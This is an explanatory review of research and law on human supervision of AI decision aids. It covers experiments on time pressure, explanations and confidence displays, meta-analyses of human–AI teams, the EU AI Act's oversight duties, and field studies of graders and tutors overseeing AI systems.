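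In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the countdown on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the countdown kept working fast after it disappeared. If the same happens at work, staff who first learn a tool during a rush may keep their hurried habits when they have more time.

People also differed a lot. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into those who followed more poor advice and those who followed less. Those who followed less did better with the AI than the AI alone or people without it, but the other group did not do so consistently. This is partly true by definition, since following bad advice lowers the score, but the result mostly held when they grouped people by the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. An exploratory analysis of people working against the clock found that having to answer first raised the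 score on hard aliens from 55% to 70% for those who followed more poor advice, and only slowed the others down. A system could in principle track how someone uses its advice and change the order accordingly, but the experiment didn't test this.

### A countdown that people didn't need

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes an experiment in which 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people alone get right about 55% of the time. Participants gave an initial answer, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the reviews, and then gave a final answer. For a third of the reviews, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

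People took about 30 seconds per review when there was no time limit but only 20 when there was a 30-second limit, and their accuracy fell slightly. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

The harm from the time limit was clearest among participants who also saw a chatbot's written reasons for the verdict. Under the time limit, they corrected fewer of their mistakes after good advice and abandoned more of their right answers after bad advice. Because both got worse, the time limit had reduced their sensitivity to whether the advice was good, not just moved their threshold for accepting it.

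The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort probably can't help someone much if they are close to guessing, so this is a weak test of whether higher stakes would help a competent supervisor.

Swaroop and colleagues describe another experiment, by Cao and colleagues, which shortened the two stages separately. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, while less time for reconsidering usually made people rely on the AI less. Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer came first, whether the AI's or their own. This explanation doesn't fully fit Haduong and Smith's participants, some of whom gave up a correct first answer when hurried. But both experiments suggest that designers should be cautious about adding an on-screen clock when the work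 doesn't need one.

### Reasons that persuade and reasons that make checking easier

Designers often add explanations to an AI's advice, hoping that people will spot bad advice by the bad reasons given for it. Early studies seemed to support this, because accuracy rose when people saw explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more, even a bad explanation, would have raised their scores. In each study, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people were with its advice and explanations.

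Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a typical participant. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw reasons, either as highlighted words or as a written argument. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone on every task, but showing reasons did not significantly improve on showing confidence alone. The reasons made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

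In a pilot with the beer reviews, the display highlighted the words that supported each of the two possible answers. This made people less likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because it stopped them from reading one positive sentence and overlooking a negative ending. But overall accuracy was lower than when the display highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer.

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people decide whether an explanation is worth reading. Put roughly, checking pays when

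(chance the advice is wrong) × (value of catching the error) > effort of checking

If checking would reveal an AI's error, an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Their over-reliance on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the result as showing that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the maze unaided.

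A maze is a favourable case because a route is hard to find but easy to check once somebody else proposes it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a less favourable one. An AI summarised a passage and explained its summary, but working through the explanation took as much effort as reading the passage, so people accepted the answer.

The two findings are compatible. Highlighting in a beer review shows which words influenced the AI, but the participant still has to read the whole review to know whether the verdict is right. Even an explanation that is easy to check can mislead if it doesn't cover what the participant needs to know. In the alien task, the explanation named a symptom that justified the recommended medicine. When the AI recommended a second-best medicine, participants could easily confirm that it would work, but this gave them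 no reason to suspect that there was a better one.

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost anything, but most of these reasons give the reader nothing to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. A quarter saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. The others also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

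None of the explanation styles changed accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, and mildly persuasive ones may have done so too. The extreme style had less effect on agreement, probably because readers found it overdone, and it made people slower. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, so people had become worse at telling wrong predictions from right ones.

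Haduong and Smith's results are a partial exception. Participants who saw a chatbot's reasons were more accurate overall than those who saw highlighted words or no reasons, even though the researchers had asked the chatbot to justify whatever label the classifier gave. Perhaps its arguments for wrong labels were less convincing. The time limit and the threat of lost pay removed much of the benefit.

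People doing a real selection job showed similar results. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The proposals were real entries to a global health competition, and 72 of the evaluators were experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those working alone, especially when it was to reject. Adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve the quality of their decisions.

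Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a newer version of the paper has less favourable results. In the 2025 version, evaluators in both AI groups did better than those working alone, but in the newer one, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons discouraged correct overrides, so evaluators turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. An override counts as correct here if it agrees with the panel, since nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have succeeded.

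*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they judged shift plans made by an AI. Participants liked getting explanations, but accepted about as many plans with them as without them. With explanations, they looked less at the plan, where any mistake would have been, which suggests that reading the explanation took the place of checking the plan.

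### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think for themselves, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's, or by making them wait. The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). Their designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The benefit was larger for people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard and may need forcing least.

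Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Answering first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment either. In the alien task, answering first clearly reduced over-reliance only under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that their unfamiliar logic puzzles made everyone think carefully anyway, in which case forcing would make little difference.

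*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found that requiring participants to write their own response based on a text before seeing the AI's didn't protect the quality of their work from the AI's errors. Participants relied on the AI more when this step was absent, which the paper interprets as people saving effort after a tiring requirement. A simpler reading is that the step reduced reliance while it applied, as intended, but relying less didn't improve the work.

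These results suggest why forcing people to think helps in some settings and not others. It can help only if they would otherwise have skipped the thinking, if their own judgement is good enough to expose the machine's errors, and if they are willing to stand by that judgement, unlike the heart-sound participants who gave up correct first answers.

Forcing also slows people down. Under time pressure, those who answered first took about a third longer per alien. The 2024 writing study therefore recommends forcing only when the AI isn't highly confident, much as tiered drug warnings interrupt most strongly for the gravest risks. Supervisors would find this easier to tolerate, but nothing would prompt them to think when the AI is confident and wrong, and those errors are the hardest to notice.

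### Evidence without a verdict

All these designs start from a recommendation. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that a machine should often omit it and instead help people weigh the evidence for and against each possible answer, an approach he calls evaluative AI. A CT tool built this way might show which features of the scan suggest fresh blood and which suggest old calcium, and leave the conclusion to the radiologist.

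Benk and Miller tested the idea with 290 people. Each puzzle had 16 words, some of them red herrings, and participants had to judge whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. The first of these got only the recommendation, the second also got an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group got the tools but no recommendation.

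The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in threshold, meaning how much evidence a person needed before declaring a theme present. All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the scale of c, and the one with an explanation lowered it most. People who had only the tools had about the same threshold as people with no AI.

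For example, suppose someone has a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model. They would recognise 34% of the themes that are present and wrongly report 3% of those that aren't. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to 47% and 6%. If each theme stood for a suspect in a criminal investigation, the number of false accusations would double.

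A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. If themes are present half the time and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is zero, so the person in this example was far too cautious and the recommendation moved their threshold in the right direction. The shift becomes a bias when false alarms are especially harmful or themes are rare. A designer has to know which conditions apply before deciding whether the shift is a fault.

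Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise doesn't protect people. Their evidence is that people who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. That is weaker than showing that a recommendation moved experts as far as novices. Also, none of the participants were professionals doing their own job.

People who had only the tools and no recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation. The tools-only group also improved most in sensitivity between the practice and test rounds. That improvement might make up for the extra time in a job someone does for years, but 20 puzzles are too few to tell.

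### A short list of candidates

A machine can give a short list of answers instead of one answer or none. Statisticians call the list a conformal prediction set if it is built to include the right answer at a stated rate. To build one, the designer takes several hundred past cases with known answers and notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each. If 90% of those probabilities are 0.08 or higher, the machine then lists every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.08 in a new case. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right answer about 90% of the time.

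The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so lists for common diseases may nearly always contain the right diagnosis, and lists for rare ones much less often. The guarantee no longer holds if the patients change or the hospital buys a different scanner.

Whether a list is better than a single verdict depends on how well the person can choose from it. Let a be how often the machine's top answer is right, s how often the list contains the right answer, and q how often the person then picks it. Choosing from the list is more accurate than accepting the top answer if

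s × q > a

If the top answer is right 75% of the time and the list contains the right answer 90% of the time, a person must choose correctly in more than 83% of the cases where the right answer is listed to do better than always taking the top one. A doctor who knows the patient's history might manage that with three candidates, but someone with no more information than the machine probably couldn't.

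A list of one option also suggests that the case is easy, whereas a list of six suggests that it needs attention. For a yes/no judgement such as offside or haemorrhage, the only useful lists are "yes", "no" and "either", so the display gives a verdict in some cases and leaves the others to the person.

### Showing confidence and handing over cases

A confidence figure is supposed to help people decide when to rely on the machine and when to rely on themselves. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time overall, 98% on the half of cases where it is confident and 62% on the rest. Someone who accepts everything is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepts the confident half and decides the rest alone, with 75% accuracy, is right 86.5% of the time. But cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If the person is right on only 60% of them, the total falls to 79%, which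 is worse than accepting everything.

A confidence display therefore helps when its figures are accurate and, on the cases where the machine is unsure, the person is better than the machine or has something to add. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, people did well with the confidence display alone. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which showing the AI's uncertainty improved decisions compared with showing only its prediction. But the radiologists in Agarwal's study did no better on average with exact probabilities, because they counted some of the evidence twice.

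Adding written reasons can counteract a confidence display. According to Marusich and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a language model's explanation tend to overestimate how likely the model is to be right, compared with its own confidence.

The system can also show advice only where it is likely to help. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen, who trained a program on past decisions about who would reoffend. The program displayed the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. This improved their combined results, and Ma and colleagues found much the same for predictions of income. Nobody had to interpret a percentage, which avoids the radiologists' mistake. Building such a program requires a record of how people did on similar cases without help, which few workplaces keep.

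Rare advice may also be harder to resist, so it matters more that it is correct. Noti and Chen found that people relied more on recommendations they saw less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same among participants who sometimes got advice before answering, sometimes after and sometimes not at all. Without a countdown, these participants followed poor advice that came first significantly more than people who always saw advice first. With the countdown there was no such difference, possibly because everyone was already relying on the advice.

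Neither confidence displays nor selective hand-over helps supervisors catch errors that the machine makes with high confidence. In the example, the machine is wrong on 2% of its confident cases, so a supervisor who accepts all of these cases will miss one error in every 100 judgements.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

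People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

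The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss for decisions probably isn't. Showing explanations or confidence made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. This result averages over tasks where such displays should help and tasks where they shouldn't, so it doesn't rule out the cases described above.

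The relative skill of the person and the machine mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which one research team used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

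A person who can't tell good advice from bad would score 69% on the hotel reviews by taking the AI's answer 78% of the time and their own otherwise, so that result requires no skill at supervising. On the bird images, choosing blindly between answers that were right 81% and 73% of the time couldn't give 90%, so people must have known something about when the AI was wrong.

When people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, the result counts strongly against the combination only where the AI could work alone. If the law or a safety rule requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with unaided people. The baseline is also slightly too strict, because it uses the higher of two measured scores in each experiment, people alone or the AI alone, and chance may have raised that score.

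### Practice, feedback and newer AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

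When people saw explanations without feedback, they and the automated system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and rests on only 24 results. Feedback could explain the difference by letting people learn whether a convincing explanation is a sign of a correct answer. But no study had randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

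Marusich and colleagues' experiment doesn't easily fit this explanation, because participants learned after every answer whether it was right, and written reasons still didn't help. But they had only 20 test cases, and a persuasive paragraph about a student's prospects may contain no usable sign of error, however long someone practises.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis predates chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and uses almost entirely new studies. AI agents find and read the papers, calculate the results, and update them as new papers appear. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* included 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results could also be compared with AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35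 standard deviations.

That is close to the 2024 result, so better AI has not by itself made people better supervisors. The confidence intervals overlap, so the larger loss is not evidence of a decline. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and may also have missed mistakes the agents made.

Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone this time. This doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, because if explanations mainly make people follow the AI more, they should increase those gains whenever the AI is better than the person. People and AI together also did better, on both measures, when they handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The newer correlation doesn't establish that dividing the work causes the improvement, because researchers who divide the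 work may also choose tasks that divide easily.

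## Designing the supervisor's job: European law and field studies

Most of those experiments changed what the supervisor saw or when they saw it. An employer also decides who does the job, how many cases they get, and what happens to supervisors who override the system. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for these conditions between the company that builds an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer), such as a hospital that buys a CT tool.

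### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. In the official text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

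- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities, who are probably among the main users, are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

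The word "separately" matters because a second checker who simply follows the first adds nothing. Suppose each checker rejects 40% of false matches and 2% of true ones. If they judge independently and either can block a match, together they reject 64% of false matches and about 4% of true ones. Their combined d′ is about 2.1, compared with 1.8 for one person. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the figures stay at 40% and 2%. The EDPS notes that having two people judge at the same time, without knowing each other's answers, reduces their influence on each other.

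The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Otherwise they can organise the work as they like. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case.

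None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as a CT tool, now start eight months later, on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

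The delay is partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now only have to take measures to support this. Article 26 still requires training for the supervisors of high-risk systems.

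### A bias that is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it will be hard to enforce. The article requires awareness, which is a state of mind, and a provider could try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would fall short, because the article also requires effective oversight. The evidence supports their doubts about warnings, since even training flight crews about the bias didn't help them notice problems that the automation had missed.

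A court usually examines a particular decision, but a single decision can rarely show automation bias. If a bank clerk accepts a credit score that turns out to be wrong, the clerk may have deferred to the machine, or may have checked carefully and found nothing. To tell which, an investigator needs many decisions or an experiment that recreates the clerk's working conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine what the bank told its staff about automation bias, or check the logs for approvals too quick to have involved any reading. But the bank may already have deleted logs more than six months old.

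To say that a supervisor missed an error by accepting an output, someone also has to establish that the output was wrong, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A supervisor could reasonably decide that the process was fair. EU discrimination law also depends more on context than on such ratios.

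The Act's division of duties also doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Providers control the display and instructions, and deployers control workload and training, but only the article on providers' duties mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address it too, as part of the training and support that Article 26 requires, but a court might not agree.

The Act doesn't mention the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight. A provider who worries about compliance therefore has a reason to make supervisors more suspicious, which can lead to false overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge of decisions. Those errors can harm others, such as an applicant who is refused a loan because a clerk wrongly overrode a favourable score.

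A provider can also avoid Article 14 by judging for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. Automation bias could still affect that person. An organisation that meets the AI Act's requirements may still break EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders' decisions depended decisively on it, even though bank staff had the final say.

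Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research. Providers would then have to update their measures as psychologists learn which ones work.

### Checklists and planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways an inspector could check compliance: using a checklist or testing the supervisors. A checklist might ask whether the supervisor has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. It is easy to use, but an organisation can pass it without catching any errors. The programmers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command, which would satisfy a checklist question about the power to override, yet 86% approved a dangerous command. Some organisations offer even less evidence. *EU AI Act deployer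 evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

The alternative is to test supervisors by having them work with the system for a while and counting how many known errors they catch. This requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest that an inspector could start with a checklist and add a test if the answers aren't clear enough.

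The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the result has to be. If h is the true detection rate, a test that estimates it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, needs about

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) ÷ 0.1²

This gives 96 errors if supervisors catch half of them, 61 if they catch 80%, and 35 if they catch 90%. The tester doesn't know the catch rate beforehand, so planning for about 100 errors is safest. Halving the margin to five points would require about four times as many.

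If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a test with 100 planted errors takes 5,000 cases. A supervisor who handles 50 cases a day would need 100 working days to complete it, while a team of ten would need ten. But each member of the team would see only ten planted errors, so an individual's detection rate could be off by about 30 points in either direction. Testing a department is therefore much easier than testing a person. Even the department's figure would be less certain than the formula gives if its staff differ a lot and the inspector wants to know how future staff will do.

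Planting more errors would shorten the test, but supervisors who keep finding mistakes will probably start looking harder, so the test would be a poor measure of how they perform when errors are rare. An inspector also needs the false-override rate. If it is around 2%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct judgements. Ordinary work includes plenty of these, but someone has to verify that they were correct.

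Planting errors is risky, because the tester has to remove any that the supervisor misses before they do harm. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they think of. In Allegheny County, a test might well have left out scores based on incomplete records, because nobody knew that the database queries were failing.

The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which is already used in X-ray bag screening. It inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback that most supervisors of accurate machines seldom get, though it doesn't tell them about real threats they missed.

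### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight that policies require of them, but doesn't specify what goes wrong in a given workplace. The EDPS breaks the problem down into twelve assumptions that organisations make, and gives a case where each one failed.

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot didn't detect a white truck against a bright sky |
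| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automated advice doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when the suggested mammogram ratings were wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
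| Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group couldn't change the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic controls before two fatal crashes |
| Supervisors have suitable means of overriding | Polish employment advisers had little time or guidance for changing jobseekers' categories |
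| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Supervisors know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in using a domestic-violence risk score |
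| They are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian |
| They intend to reduce the risk | Australian officials worked to targets for issuing welfare debt notices |

These cases show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often. Some also hold under some conditions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer easier to check, and the Colorado social workers made better decisions with a score than without one. The list is therefore most useful as a set of points to check before introducing a system.

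Most of the EDPS's recommended measures concern the organisation. Training should include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, since research has found that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. Supervisors should also know which kind of mistake does more harm in their job, and get criteria for cases with no clear right answer. The time allowed should depend on the judgement, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

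The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine how people use the system. An audit in Spain found that police followed a domestic-violence risk tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement.

When an organisation has too many cases to review them all, it can check a sample, with more from cases that are risky or where the system is unsure. This finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and it doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. Appeals and complaints can reveal other mistakes, but mostly those where someone wrongly loses a benefit, because people who wrongly receive one have no reason to complain.

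None of this can justify a system that shouldn't be in use at all. The EDPS, for example, thinks employers should reject outright software that supposedly recognises job applicants' emotions.

### Twelve people and an AI grader

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience, in groups of three, supervised an AI that marked tests in programming or psychology. They had 20 minutes to check 82 marked answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

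Most of the markers began by marking every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. On reflection, they preferred to check only some of the work, such as answers given zero or full marks, unusual answers, and tests just below the pass mark.

What participants looked for affected how they felt about the work. One, who concentrated on answers with full marks, felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another in the same group looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience. But supervisors looking for harsh marks will miss most of the generous ones, so an employer that cares about both kinds of error can't let supervisors decide what to look for based entirely on what they find satisfying.

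The groups then designed their ideal screens on paper. Faas and colleagues drew twelve considerations for designers from these ideas and a theory of what makes work satisfying.

| Good work is | What to consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline fails |
| Within the person's mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's own role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
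| Autonomous | Choice of when to work; choice of method | Saving a test for later |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues; with the people affected; with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for funny or strange answers |
| Tolerable | Amount of work; conflict between the person's role and the AI's | Asking the AI to mark a test again instead of changing the mark |

Some of these considerations conflict. A friendly, human-like AI may make the work less lonely but also make its advice harder to resist. Some participants wanted the option to change marks removed, because it tempted them to re-mark everything. Removing it would make their role clearer, but could break Article 14 if the AI kept giving the same wrong mark and the supervisor had no other way to reverse it.

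The considerations are untested ideas for designers to weigh. The participants supervised the AI for only 20 minutes, on paper, and nobody tried out the finished designs. Faas and colleagues didn't report how many wrong marks people caught, so we can't tell from the workshops which approach to checking works best.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The same research group then studied supervision as part of a real job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises, and the tutors read anonymised conversations afterwards. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading. They couldn't stop a bad hint from reaching a student, but their comments could help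 improve later hints.

At a workshop after six weeks, tutors called the work boring, tiring and tedious, and seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments had any effect. In week 9 the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a button for saving conversations for later
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
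- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' comments, to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing

Tutors most liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which one said created "a sense of community". Some had already been sharing anonymised conversations privately. In questionnaires, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, though all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page made tutors notice how little contact the work still offered, especially with students.

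The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, and it tested six changes at once, so it can't show how much each change helped. Tutors also had only about three weeks with the new version. Faas and colleagues measured how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's mistakes tutors found, so it is unclear whether a more enjoyable screen made them better supervisors.

### What a better screen couldn't change

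At the end of the study, all eight tutors still raised concerns about whether their comments made a difference. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant's instructions changed only once. A better display of results couldn't have helped much because there were so few to show. The tutors needed the course team to use their comments regularly and tell them what had changed.

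The tutors also did not agree on how the assistant should behave. One tutor described seeing something as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. The screen could display a standard or show where tutors disagreed, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it.

The tutors found their workload manageable, but one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors tended to judge the workload by whether the work seemed worthwhile, so reducing the weekly quota might not have satisfied them. In Poland, by contrast, excessive workloads made it hard for employment advisers to question the algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories. The advisers had formal authority to change a category, but the EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher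 authorities. Redesigning the advisers' screens could not have removed that pressure.

Supervisors may also have good reasons to care more about their employer's goals than the machine's errors. In the Australian Robodebt case, staff were supposed to review debt notices generated by matching income records. Management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

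Making the work more rewarding can also make people worse at supervising. Several tutors said they enjoyed learning from the assistant, which is one of the few rewards that doesn't depend on seeing their comments take effect. But Faas and colleagues warn that these tutors may come to judge the assistant by standards they learned from it, and so become less able to notice when it is wrong.
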